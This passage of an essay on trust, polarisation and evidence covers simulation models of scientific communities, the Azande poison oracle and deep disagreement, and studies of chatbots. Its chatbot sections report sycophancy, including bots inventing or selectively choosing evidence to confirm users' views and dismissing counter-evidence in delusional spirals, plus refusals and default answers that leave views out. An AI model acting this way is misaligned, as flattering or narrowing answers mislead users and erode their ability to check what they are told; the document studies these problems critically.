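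In the simulation, each scientist chooses between two actions. Everybody knows that action A succeeds half the time. Action B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. They start with random degrees of belief that B is better. In each round, those whose belief is above 0.5 try B a set number of times and share the results with the whole community. The others use A, which yields no new information. If everybody takes all results at face value, the group always ends in agreement, usually on B. But sometimes a run of bad luck persuades everyone to stop trying B, and then nobody can discover the mistake.

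O'Connor and Weatherall then add distrust. They let d be the distance between two scientists' beliefs and m a multiplier that sets how quickly trust falls with distance. When a colleague reports a result, the listener's confidence that the result is genuine is

1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − p),

where p is how probable that result seemed to her beforehand. If the two hold the same belief, d is 0 and she accepts the result completely. Once m × d reaches 1, her confidence equals p, which is what she would have thought without the report, so it teaches her nothing. In between, she uses a rule devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for uncertain evidence. She works out what she would believe if the result were genuine and what she would believe if it weren't, and averages the two according to her confidence.

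Under this rule, even good results can widen the gap between two scientists. In one of the paper's examples, a scientist at 0.6 tries B with good results and moves to 0.88. A colleague at 0.3 discounts the same results and moves only to 0.45. Both are closer to the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the colleague will trust the next report less.

Stable camps form only when the distrust multiplier m is greater than 1. Two beliefs can't be more than 1 apart, so when m is 1 or less, even the most convinced scientist keeps some influence over the most sceptical. The group eventually agrees, though at m = 1 this takes two to three times as long as it does without distrust. With m at 1.1, a scientist whose belief is 0.04 ignores one at 0.99. With m at 2, scientists ignore any colleague whose belief differs from theirs by 0.5 or more. In the stable state, one camp is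 almost certain that B is better, and everyone else is at 0.5 or below, too far away to learn from them. These sceptics have also stopped trying B themselves, so they get no evidence that could change their minds.

Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 50% of runs ended in stable camps, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the error. They warn that these percentages depend on the settings, so the trends are more informative. The larger the multiplier, the more often the community split and the more scientists ended up with the false belief. In a second version, scientists treated a distant colleague's result as less likely to be real because that colleague reported it, much as Ann treated the suspected liar. The sceptics' credence then fell below 0.01, and in most settings more scientists ended up wrong than in the first version.

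Camps form in the model even though everyone reads everything, which suggests that shared reading habits don't rule out echo chambers. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that, beyond some distance in belief, a colleague's evidence has no positive effect at all. O'Connor and Weatherall tried several other discounting formulas and got similar results only when this was true. If a little influence always remains, the camps are not stable, though they may last a very long time. The model doesn't show whether real Lyme researchers ever give a colleague's evidence no weight at all.

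Real people also disagree about many things at once. In a related model, from *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), agents hold several beliefs and base their trust on all of them. *The emergence of polarised groups through source filtering* describes a model in which people judge a source by how well its other beliefs fit with their own, and unrelated opinions come to cluster into opposing sets. A scientist could then stop listening to a colleague on one subject because they disagree about another.

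### Agents who learn whom to trust

O'Connor and Weatherall's scientists judge a colleague by a fixed formula, whereas agents in Laputa, a simulation program by Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson, learn whom to trust from the messages they receive. The agents can investigate a single proposition, p, but can only tell each other "p" or "not-p". Each agent has a degree of belief in p and, for each source, assigns probabilities to how accurate that source might be, from always wrong to always right. If the average of those possible accuracies, weighted by probability, is above one half, the agent counts a message as evidence for what it says, and if it is below one half, as evidence for the opposite. The same rule applies to Ann's two cases, since she expected the possible guesser to be right 70% of the time and the possible liar 42% of the time.

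Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian simulation model of group deliberation and polarization*, found that like-minded agents in Laputa grow more extreme and trust each other more as they talk. In one set of 1,000 simulated groups, the agents trusted each other, leaned very slightly towards p on average, and could not consult anything outside the group. After ten rounds, nearly all of them were certain of p. This is a pure case of bootstrapped corroboration, since the agents received no new evidence about p.

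Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, simulated 285 kinds of Laputa group with different starting opinions and levels of trust. Every kind polarised to some degree, and most polarised as far as possible. Switching off the updating of trust slowed polarisation but did not stop it. Preventing agents from repeating themselves until they had learned something new did not stop it either. They suggest that the agents are not fully rational because they do not treat disagreement as evidence that their own judgement might be poor, which philosophers call higher-order evidence.

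Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, replies that this can't be the cause. Pallavicini and her colleagues want disagreement to lower an agent's trust in its own investigations, but Laputa agents also polarise when nobody investigates anything. He thinks they polarise because they allow that a source may be biased and judge it by whether it says what they expect. This is a good reply to the specific proposal, but it doesn't answer the more general worry, because disagreement could also lower an agent's confidence in the opinion it already holds.

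A simplification in Laputa also explains some of the polarisation. In Olsson's example, John and Mary start with beliefs in p of 0.25 and 0.75, and both think a source is about as accurate as a coin toss, though possibly somewhat better or worse. The source repeatedly reports "p", and their beliefs move apart from the second message on. If John had kept track of the combinations as Ann did, his belief would not have moved. His doubts about the source are symmetrical, so a string of "p" messages fits "p is true and the source is fairly accurate" exactly as well as "p is false and the source is equally inaccurate". Laputa agents drift because they update belief and trust separately and begin each round as if the two were unrelated. Pallavicini and her colleagues call this an assumption of mathematical convenience.

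Careful agents can still diverge, but by less. If Ben starts at 0.2 and gives the suspected liar a 60% chance of being reliable, an endless run of denials takes him to 0.14, while Ann goes from 0.8 to 0.86. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* concludes more generally that ideally rational agents can polarise even when they share an infinite stream of evidence.

### Rational, or only coherent

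Olsson concludes that polarisation can be rational, meaning that the agents' probabilities are coherent. Coherent agents can still be badly mistaken about the world, including about whom to trust. He adds that a group can get closer to the truth on average while it polarises. If p is true, and John starts at 0.1 and Mary at 0.75, they end up near 0 and 1, and their average belief in the truth rises from 0.425 to about 0.5. John ends up further from the truth, but the average still rises because Mary's belief increases by about 0.25 while his falls by only about 0.1.

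Under ordinary Bayesian assumptions, coherence requires your belief today to equal the average of the beliefs you might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is, as Ann's 0.85 and 0.74 averaged out at 0.8. *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* points out that people's opinions often move in directions they could have predicted, which breaks this rule. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst agrees that predictable polarisation is irrational on the standard assumptions, but rejects those assumptions.

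O'Connor and Weatherall make the more modest claim that discounting people whose views seem wrong is reasonable for an individual but bad for the group. If a paediatrician tells you that cow's milk contains no nutrition, you are right to doubt whatever she tells you next. They also describe a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which one scientist produces biased data, as researchers for the tobacco industry did, and the community does better when its members can learn to ignore him.

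The agents in these models are coherent, and some of their distrust is sensible, but they are badly placed to find the truth because they use their own opinions to judge the people who might correct them. Ann could work out that more denials from the same source will never settle the matter, and a rational person who noticed this would look for a test. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results keep differing from most other people's, instead of sources whose conclusions differ from one's own. This comes closer to weighing evidence by track record, though it would fail in a society where most sources are corrupt or copy each other. They also propose asking independent researchers to review the Lyme evidence, in the hope that each side would trust people whose views are closer to its own.

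### Chatbots that agree with their users

Laputa agents come to trust whoever tells them what they already believe. A chatbot can keep telling its users what they already believe. Researchers call a chatbot's bias towards agreeing with its user's opinions and validating them "sycophancy". Training on users' ratings encourages it, because users tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

The measurements are patchy. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets on climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. On average the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, and the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 6.2. Even the newest of the five, such as GPT-3.5, are now very old. The ratio also doesn't distinguish flattery from a model's own leanings, since a chatbot that agrees that climate change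 is a serious threat may simply have learned that it is. A rough estimate from SycEval, a test that Aaron Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, is that 50% to 70% of answers from several leading models of the time were sycophantic.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of people who became caught up in delusions while talking to chatbots. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, though these users are an unusual group, so the figure is not a general rate. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbots also sometimes dismissed counter-evidence that users raised. Agreement alone does not make a chatbot an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense, which requires teaching people to distrust outsiders, but dismissing counter-evidence comes closer.

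In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulate a perfectly Bayesian user to test whether she would be safe from such spiraling. She is unsure whether a claim such as "vaccines are safe" is true. In each round she voices an opinion, and the surer she is of a view, the more often she voices it. The bot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial bot passes on one of them at random. A sycophantic bot reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. The bot is sycophantic in some fraction of rounds, but the user assumes it is always impartial.

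Each report that favours the false view multiplies the user's odds on that view by 1.5, so twelve more reports for it than against it take the user from undecided to over 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues counted how often this happened within 100 rounds, in 10,000 simulated conversations for each level of sycophancy. It almost never happened with an impartial bot, but it happened in half the conversations with a bot that was always sycophantic. Even a bot that was sycophantic in one round out of ten misled users measurably more often than an impartial one. A bot that made things up at random misled users less often than one that made up what they wanted to hear.

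Restricting the bot to true statements reduces the problem but does not remove it. Even when vaccines are safe, at least one of the two pieces of evidence points the other way 64% of the time. A flattering bot can then show a worried user a true but worrying headline, whereas an impartial bot would show her one only 40% of the time. Assaad's *Multi-Option Polarization* distinguishes two ways in which rational agents polarise, by interpreting the same evidence differently or by receiving different evidence. Two users of the same factual bot could polarise in the second way without either hearing a falsehood.

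Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the bot may be flattering her. She updates her beliefs about the claim and the bot's sycophancy together, as Ann did with her source. This protects her much better, and works very well against a heavily sycophantic bot because she notices the pattern and stops listening. She is most vulnerable to moderate flattery, since the bot is then informative often enough to be worth listening to. A bot that selects true facts does her more harm than one that invents them, because selection is harder to detect.

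The paper calls its ideal user an upper limit on how well people could resist. That seems too pessimistic in one respect, because the simulated user has no other source. A real user could ask a doctor, or put the opposite opinion to the same chatbot and see whether it agreed with that too. The model also starts from an evenly balanced question, while many reported delusions are far-fetched. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. A Bayesian who gave that idea one chance in a thousand would at first voice it about once in a thousand rounds, so the bot would hardly ever have the chance to agree. The simulation therefore explains how a chatbot can sway an undecided user better than it explains how anyone arrives at a belief like his. Torres came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him, but that did not stop his spiral either.

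## The Azande poison oracle and disagreement over what counts as evidence

Ann could settle her doubts about a suspected liar by running a test she already trusted. People who disagree about which tests to trust can't settle their dispute this way. Anthropologists and philosophers have long argued about this problem using the example of the poison oracle of the Azande, a people of Central Africa. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied the Azande in the late 1920s and described the oracle in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937).

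### How the oracle worked

The poison, called benge, came from the root of a creeper and acted like strychnine. Azande considered the oracle the highest authority in their affairs, according to the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, a catalogue entry for one of the anthropologist's photographs. They might ask it who was bewitching a sick relative or whether a journey was safe. They consulted it away from their homes, often at the edge of the fields, to keep the matter secret and avoid pollution and witchcraft. An operator held a fowl's beak and poured the poison in, while a questioner sat nearby and spoke to the poison.

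A firm answer required two fowls. The questioner might tell the poison to kill the first fowl if a certain neighbour was the witch, and then to spare the second fowl if the neighbour was the witch. The neighbour was judged guilty if the first fowl died and the second lived, and innocent if the reverse happened. If both died or both lived, the answers contradicted each other and there was no verdict.

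The reversal is a clever control because it stops strong poison from convicting almost everybody. Suppose the poison kills nine fowls in ten, whatever anyone asks. A test with one fowl would convict nine neighbours in ten. With two fowls, the chance of a conviction is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and the chance of an acquittal is 0.1 × 0.9, also 9%. The other 82% of consultations give no verdict. But the verdicts that remain are no better than a coin toss. If the poison kills half the fowls, half of all consultations will give consistent answers by chance, and a believer could easily take that as evidence that the oracle knows the answer.

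When the answers conflicted, Azande might say that someone had gathered the wrong creeper or broken a taboo, that the poison was too old, or that witchcraft had interfered. They could check a suspect batch by asking it whether the questioner would spear the moon that day. If the fowl died, which meant yes, they judged the batch bad. The test is sensible, like asking a possible liar a question you already know the answer to, but a poison that killed half the fowls at random would pass it half the time.

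Later events seldom exposed a wrong verdict. A man asked the oracle whether his neighbour was bewitching him at that moment, rather than whether the neighbour was a witch in general, so an acquittal a month later would not contradict the earlier conviction.

The rule about two fowls applied to welcome and unwelcome answers alike, so Azande were not just throwing out verdicts they disliked. But they never counted the failures as evidence against oracles in general. F. Allan Hanson's *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) reports the same pattern with healers. A failed cure could count as evidence that one witch-doctor was a fraud, but never that witch-doctors in general had no power.

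Evans-Pritchard's explanation, which Hanson quotes, is that Azande thought was a closed system that accounted for its own failures. When experience contradicted one mystical notion, the Azande appealed to another. Oracles could also help to establish those other notions. For example, sorcery was one of the things that could spoil an oracle, and Evans-Pritchard writes that the Azande blamed a misfortune on sorcery instead of witchcraft only if there was strong evidence and an oracle then confirmed it.

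### Defences added to a belief and defences built into it

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman distinguish two ways a belief system can survive such a failure. Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, defines an immunizing strategy as an argument that protects a belief system from criticism or evidence but is independent of that system. An epistemic defence mechanism has the same effect but is built into the system. By these definitions, blaming an old batch of poison is an immunizing strategy, since anybody can believe that goods spoil. Blaming witchcraft is a defence mechanism, because the oracle was used mainly to detect witches and belief in witches already provided the excuse.

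Boudry lists five types of protection, any of which can be added or built in.

1. *Shifting meanings.* Believers keep a claim vague enough to fit many outcomes, or shrink it once it has failed. Jehovah's Witnesses had predicted the Second Coming for 1873–74, and afterwards argued that Christ had returned as an invisible spirit.
2. *Explaining backwards.* Believers infer a hidden cause from the very result they want to explain. A water diviner said that he didn't count his failures because his powers weren't working at those times and he was only guessing.
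3. *Conspiracy thinking.* Believers turn contrary evidence, or the existence of critics, into support. Freud explained that people rejected psychoanalysis because they were struggling with their own repressed wishes.
4. *Changing the rules.* Believers reject the standard by which critics want to judge them. Some homeopaths hold that every patient is unique, so it makes no sense to compare groups of patients in a trial.
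5. *Escape clauses.* Believers bring in an undetectable factor when a prediction fails. Some parapsychologists have proposed that sceptical observers give off a negative psychic force, "catapsi", that cancels the ordinary kind.

The Azande explanations fit the second and fifth types best. When a result was contradictory, Azande could infer that something had interfered, and witchcraft left no trace that an outsider could examine.

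Scientists make similar excuses, but Boudry points out that a scientist puzzled by something under a microscope has independent ways to check what went wrong. He also notes that people use bad excuses selectively. An astrologer may dismiss the evidence of a failed forecast from a birth date by saying that the stars at conception mattered more, but he doesn't bring up conception when the forecast comes true.

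The two kinds of defence are hard to tell apart. Parapsychologists often say that psychic powers avoid detection. That could be an excuse for failed experiments or part of what they mean by psychic powers, and Boudry thinks nobody has the authority to decide which. An excuse can also become doctrine over time. He adds that believers need not be scheming when this happens, since the reply may come from the belief system itself.

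Beliefs can also persist without any special doctrine. *Belief traps* (Scheffer, Borsboom and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple model in which perceiving more supporting evidence strengthens a person's belief, and stronger belief makes the person perceive more supporting evidence. If both effects are strong enough, belief and disbelief are each stable over a wide range of objective evidence, but past a certain point a little more contrary evidence makes the belief collapse. A doctrine that predicts the contrary evidence could remove that tipping point, because believers would have no reason to count that evidence against the belief.

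### When people disagree about the tests

A sceptic and a Zande elder might agree on which fowls died and still disagree about what the deaths showed. This would be a deep disagreement, an idea that comes largely from Robert Fogelin's essay "The Logic of Deep Disagreements". Fogelin argued that arguments work only when the parties share background beliefs and ways of settling questions. Even careful, consistent and unprejudiced people can lack that shared background. In the abortion dispute, for example, two people can accept the same biology and disagree about whether a fetus has the moral standing of a person. Fogelin concluded that such disputes have no rational resolution.

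He was drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose last notes were published as *On Certainty*. Wittgenstein observed that we can raise doubts only because we exempt some propositions from doubt, and he compared the exempt propositions to the hinges on which a door turns. A historian who checks the date of a battle takes for granted that the Earth existed at the time. Philosophers now call such assumptions hinge propositions. The Azande's belief in the general power of oracles looks like one, since they took it for granted even when they questioned particular batches of poison.

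Wittgenstein imagined people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. He asked whether, in calling them wrong, we would just be attacking their way of thinking from within our own. He thought we could give them reasons, but that these would run out, and "at the end of reasons comes persuasion". His example was missionaries converting people.

Michael Lynch explains why people run out of reasons to defend a basic method. They have to show that it is reliable, and at some point they have to use the method itself to do so, which is called epistemic circularity. For instance, if you check your eyesight by reading an instrument, you are using your eyes. Lynch's typical case is a dispute about the distant past between someone who trusts the fossil record and someone who trusts a holy book. Each can support their method only by means that the other rejects.

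All basic methods may be circular in this way without being equally good, because some can fail their own tests. Someone who relies on their eyes may reach for a stick that looks bent in water and find it is straight. The oracle failed its own test whenever two fowls gave contradictory answers. Azande then cancelled the verdict but did not doubt the oracle.

Lynch thinks that when people have no further reasons to believe in a method, they can still have practical reasons to adopt it. He asks which methods they would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it, and expects them to prefer methods that anyone can use and repeat, such as studying fossils, to private revelation. But a believer who thinks that salvation depends on the holy book has no obvious reason to set it aside while choosing, so the argument is most useful among people who already want to live under common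 rules.

### Whether outsiders can judge the oracle

The philosopher Peter Winch thought that Evans-Pritchard was wrong to measure the Azande against science. According to Steven Lukes's *Synopsis of Winch*, Winch denied that Azande ideas about witchcraft were a theory with which they tried to gain a "quasi-scientific understanding of the world". Azande believed that witchcraft passes from father to son, which seems to imply that one proven witch makes his whole male line witches, but they did not draw this conclusion. Winch thought that a European who presses their thought "where it would not naturally go" is the one who misunderstands. He saw their magic more as a way of coming to terms with the uncertainties of life than as bad technology for growing crops.

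Hanson also tries to explain Azande thinking in its own terms. He says scientific experiments assume that unseen laws work with mechanical regularity. Without this assumption, you can learn little about a law from a single failure. The Dinka, another people of the region, could explain a failed sacrifice by saying that Divinity had refused to respond. People who believe in powers that can refuse therefore have some reason not to test them the way scientists test physical laws.

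This reply works better for sacrifices than for the poison oracle. People who question the poison twice, and reject both answers if they conflict, are relying on it to behave regularly. They also want to know whether the neighbour is in fact the witch, and the neighbour has an interest in the answer too. Winch may be right that the rites expressed attitudes to life, but the consultations were also attempts to find something out, and outsiders can ask whether they succeeded.

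H. O. Mounce worried that arguments like Winch's could be used to protect beliefs from criticism. His essay *Understanding a Primitive Society*, which shares its title with Winch's, discusses the claim that religion cannot be criticized from outside because it is a "language game", Wittgenstein's term for a practice with its own rules for using words. Mounce notes that some people saw this as a subtle way for the religious to evade criticism, and he came to think that philosophers had misused the idea. In Boudry's terms, this would be changing the rules.

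Relativists go further than Winch needs to. Some hold that even logic varies between cultures, and *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (2011) describes how Azande beliefs became a standard test case for this view. Paul Boghossian argues against relativism about evidence in *Fear of Knowledge*. A relativist holds that a belief can be justified only relative to some system of rules, never outright. But a rule such as "observation gives you a reason to believe what you see" implies that something does justify a belief outright. If the relativist is right, the rules of every system are untrue, and it is hard to see why anyone should follow their own.

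Boghossian accepts that people can't defend their basic rules for judging evidence without some circular reasoning. He thinks they may still rely on those rules until they have a good reason for doubt, such as meeting a rival system with impressive results. This is reasonable, but it also lets a Zande elder rely on the oracle until he meets someone whose record impresses him. Boghossian's view counters the claim that every system is equally correct, but it doesn't show how two people with different systems could settle their dispute.

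Another reply is that real disputants usually share more standards of evidence than the philosophical examples suggest. Boghossian cites Cardinal Bellarmine, who used Scripture to argue against Galileo's astronomy. Bellarmine relied on his eyes to read Scripture and in everyday matters, so Galileo could ask him why observation should count on Earth but not in the heavens.

The Azande shared a great deal with Evans-Pritchard. He reported that most of their talk was common sense and that they accepted incompetence as the cause of some failures. They also knew about fraud, spoiled goods and checks with known answers. A sceptic could have used these shared methods by getting the elders to approve a batch of poison and then asking it a hundred questions whose answers everybody knew. If about half the verdicts were wrong, the elders could still blame witchcraft, but they would have to explain why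 it had spoiled a batch they had just approved.

The anthropologist Robin Horton offered a reason why this might not have persuaded them. According to Hanson, Horton thought that African traditional thought had no alternative to its basic theories, so a person who gave them up would have had to believe the world was chaotic. Horton generalised about a whole continent, and some anthropologists entirely reject the idea that such thought is closed. *Witchcraft and Selfcraft* cites Michael Taussig's view that sorcery raises questions "opening out the world as much as closing it in". Horton's point about alternatives is still plausible for any community, because people seldom abandon a way of settling questions before they have another.

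Shared methods help much less with disputes about values. Nobody can test both sides of the abortion debate on a hundred moral questions with known answers, though each side can still point to harms and contradictions that the other recognises.

### If AI supplied the standards as well as the answers

The loop between AI and public values described so far concerns what people believe or prefer. The Azande oracle suggests a further stage, in which the same source supplies both the verdicts and the standards for judging them. This is an inference from the literature on oracles and deep disagreement, and researchers have not observed it.

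Suppose many people ask a chatbot whether a policy has done harm. Over years, they also learn from it what counts as harm, who counts as an expert and what a good argument looks like. If they doubt an answer, they may ask the chatbot how to check it, and it will recommend the same kinds of evidence and expert that it relied on for the answer. The answer would then pass the check, even though nobody planned it that way.

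Developers could carry the same standards into the next model. When people rate answers, they reward the arguments they think are good. When they say in a consultation which answers are harmful, they apply their own idea of harm. If they have learned from earlier models to think good arguments are balanced and polite, they will give low marks to an angry but correct objection. They will say in surveys that they are satisfied, and the next model will learn to produce fewer such objections. Officials and companies can also set standards directly, by defining what content is unsafe.

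When people judge answers by good standards, a wrong answer is easier to find than a gradual change in the standards themselves. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, patients fall ill and doctors notice. If it slowly narrows what people call harm, the people it harms may find that their complaints no longer count as evidence. Jakesch's experiment with an opinionated writing assistant measured a change in people's opinions about whether social media is good for society, not a change in the standards behind those opinions.

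The Azande method of reversing the question can also be used to test a chatbot. If the chatbot gives consistent answers when a user argues each side in turn, that rules out flattery, just as the second fowl ruled out poison strong enough to kill any fowl. But this consistency doesn't show that the chatbot's idea of harm is a good one.

A modern public is also much less closed than Horton's picture of the Azande. It has courts, rival experts and rival chatbots, and old books that define harm in other ways. Language models learn from text that contains many of these competing standards and can explain them if asked. Closure at this level would therefore require people to stop using the alternatives or start judging them by the chatbot's standards. One way to check for this is to have some of the chatbot's answers judged by people who have never used it, or against criteria that people wrote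 down before they used it.

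## Chatbot answers compared with a web search

All the checks on a chatbot described so far rely on outside sources, such as a rival expert or an old book. People increasingly use chatbots instead of search engines to find those sources. If chatbots leave out relevant views, their users are in an epistemic bubble.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues tried to measure how much chatbots leave out by comparing the variety of claims in chatbot answers with the variety in ordinary Google results.

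### Counting the claims

The team gave 27 language models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, such as a request to write an essay about democracy. Thirty topics were general, such as nuclear weapons and feminism, and the rest were people and events from 12 countries. Every model answered each request once from memory and once with extracts from web pages added to the request, a technique called retrieval. This produced about 1.7 million answers, which another language model split into 70 million claims.

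A program then put two claims in the same group if each implied the other. This is stricter than grouping sentences that sound alike. For example, a standard language tool gives a similarity score of 0.94 out of 1 to two contradictory sentences about whether the mathematician Claude Shannon is the father of information theory.

To turn the groups into a score, Wright and colleagues used Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to describe the variety of species in a habitat. If p is the share of all claims that fall into a group, the score is

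exp(−Σ p ln p),

where the sum runs over all the groups. If a source makes four claims equally often, it scores 4. If one claim takes up 70% of what it produces and the other three take up 10% each, it scores only 2.6, because a reader would mostly meet the same claim. A source that scores 2,000 is in effect twice as varied as one that scores 1,000.

Comparing the same number of answers from each source would favour narrow sources. A varied source has more rare claims, so a sample of a given size captures less of its range. The team therefore estimated how complete each sample was and trimmed the more complete ones to match the least complete.

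The Google baseline used the first 40 pages from a search for each topic's name, made from the United States on 1 January 2026. These samples were much less complete than those from the models, so the true gap between Google and the models is probably larger than measured.

| Source | Average score |
|---|---|
| Typical model, answering from memory | about 940 |
| Typical model, with retrieval | about 1,600 |
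| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Google, first 40 pages | 3,110 |

### Checking the headline

The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (September 2026) says that GPT-5 gives "at least 18.7 per cent less varied information than Google". This reverses the preprint's comparison, in which Google's score is 18.7% higher than GPT-5's. GPT-5 is therefore about 16% less varied than Google.

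Google's results were about three times as varied as those of the typical model answering from memory and about twice as varied as those of the typical model with retrieval. GPT-5 did much better than the other models, scoring more than five times as high as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, so taking it for a typical chatbot would also be a mistake, though a small one.

Few people read forty pages about democracy, so the comparison applies more to the public as a whole than to any one person. Someone who reads the top search result and someone who reads one chatbot answer have each read one account, and the study does not show which is broader. But thousands of people who click on different results will together pick up more claims than thousands who ask the same model in different words. This matters for bubbles because people also learn from one another, and a friend can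 fill a gap in your knowledge only if the friend has read something different.

The score has two other limits. It counts false claims as well as true ones, so some of Google's extra variety may be error. Wright and colleagues say diversity should be considered alongside accuracy. The matching program also missed about 14% of the claims that belonged in an existing group. If it missed more matches among web pages by many writers than among answers by a single model, it would have made Google look more varied than it is.

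### Which models were more varied

Newer models generally gave more varied answers than older ones, except in the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Wright and colleagues present this as a reason to worry less about "knowledge collapse", which would happen if people got most of their information through AI models that passed on an ever narrower part of it. The newest model they tested dates from August 2025, so the gap with web search may have shrunk since.

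Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. A medium-sized model answering from memory scored about 910, a small one about 220 more and a large one about 190 less. The team suspects that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same statements whenever a topic comes up. Making a model larger to improve its accuracy may therefore also make its answers more uniform.

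Retrieval added about 660 points to the average score, and topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than most. The gain was larger where the search results were more varied. The team searched from the United States, so they may have found fewer good pages about some places. Retrieval also works only as well as the pages it draws on. If language models come to write much of the web, a model with retrieval will retrieve other models' output, and its apparent support from many pages would be bootstrapped corroboration.

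Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about national topics with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. They had asked their questions in English, as many people around the world do. In five of eight countries, the claims reflected the English article significantly more than the local one, and in no country did they reflect the local article significantly more.

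### The commonest answer

A chatbot can leave a view out by giving the most common answer every time. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked ten models to write about a well-known member of one of six professions, such as a chemist or a poet, without specifying whom. They sent each request 100 times. Across ten responses to the same request, a model wrote about only two to four different people on average. When asked for a famous physicist, the models wrote about Einstein most often.

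They also report that the answers for each profession covered only 2% to 24% of the people on the matching Wikipedia list, even with all ten models combined. This low coverage is weaker evidence of narrowness than the repetition, because Wikipedia lists many people whom few would call well known. The repetition also appeared in mathematics, where a preference for famous names would not explain it. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs.

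These results can be consistent with the growing variety that Wright and colleagues found, even though Kirsten and colleagues tested some newer models, because Wright and colleagues chose the topics themselves. A model's claims about Einstein can be more varied than its predecessor's even if its answers still default to Einstein whenever the prompt leaves the choice open.

Kirsten and colleagues think a model's answers needn't always be as varied as possible. Someone who wants one sound proof is well served by Euclid's. The researchers are more concerned about a class in which every student asks for an essay on a famous physicist and gets one on Einstein. No answer is wrong, but the class learns about only one physicist. The same could happen if many citizens asked for the main objection to a new law and all received the most familiar one.

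### The existing policy

Chatbots can also default to the status quo on questions of value. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested this with climate policy dilemmas that set lower emissions against another good, such as animal welfare or consumer freedom. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one in which a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advised against the pause. When the staffer instead asked whether to repeal a pause already in force, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

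The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off in each from 1% to 100%. They gave each version to six chatbots twice, presenting the plan once as a new proposal and once as existing policy. The chatbots advised going ahead about 34% of the time when the plan was new and about 70% when it already existed.

Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports that the chatbots were 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course. That figure is an odds ratio, and the probability of the chatbots recommending it was about twice as high. The two averages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the 7.5 presumably comes from a statistical model that also adjusts for differences between the scenarios.

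A second study suggests that chatbots may be more cautious than people. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes moral dilemmas in which language models endorsed inaction more often than human participants did, even when acting might have helped more people. The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. This raises a problem for the climate result, because a chatbot that leaned towards "no" would reject proposals both to introduce a policy and to repeal it, and so would seem to favour existing policy even if it had no view about change. Careful wording could separate a preference for existing policy from a tendency to say "no", but someone deciding whether to change a policy would get much the same advice either way.

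Preferring existing arrangements can be reasonable, since change has drawbacks and a long-standing policy may have survived earlier criticism. Wynes and his colleagues do not want developers to remove this preference altogether. It is a problem when the model gives the same consideration less weight merely because acting on it would require a change, as with the risk to birds, which was equal in both versions of the wind turbine question.

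It can also slow changes that the public is already making. In almost every region the researchers studied, the chatbots recommended electric cars at a lower rate than people were buying them, perhaps because the models had learned from older text. If more people shop with a chatbot's help, its recommendations could hold back the new buying habits that would otherwise have led to updated recommendations.

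### Refusals and two-sided answers

Refusals leave views out more openly than defaults do. Someone who asks for the best case for a banned political party and gets a refusal has at least learned that there is something the chatbot won't provide, and can look elsewhere. Someone who asks for a famous physicist and gets Einstein has no such warning. (Some governments require refusals, as a later section on Chinese chatbot rules describes.)

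The measurements can also miss refusals, because a refusal contains no claims about the topic and so adds nothing to the groups that Wright and colleagues counted. A model that refused the most contentious requests and answered the rest at length might still score well.

When asked a contentious question, a chatbot often describes two sides without choosing one. Suppose someone asks whether the government should introduce a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. The chatbot might answer that supporters hope it would reduce poverty and opponents worry about its cost and its effect on work. This is fair to both groups, but it leaves out people who would rather spend the money on free housing and transport, and people who support the payment only if it replaces all other benefits. A user who had never met these positions would think there were only two sides, and might place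 everyone they later talked to on one or the other.

Unlike the other omissions, two-sided answers look like the remedy for a bubble. Kirsten and colleagues explain why balance between groups isn't enough. If three groups each know several different things, a system that passes on one item from each represents them equally but still omits most of what they know. Similarly, a chatbot can present each political party's most familiar argument and leave out the rest.

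Deciding that a question has two sides is also a judgement. A chatbot that describes two sides on whether a vaccine causes a disease may make a weak claim look better supported than it is. One that gives a single answer to a moral question treats the question as settled. Users see the answer but not the decision about whether their question was open or settled.

### What developers' tests of political balance can detect

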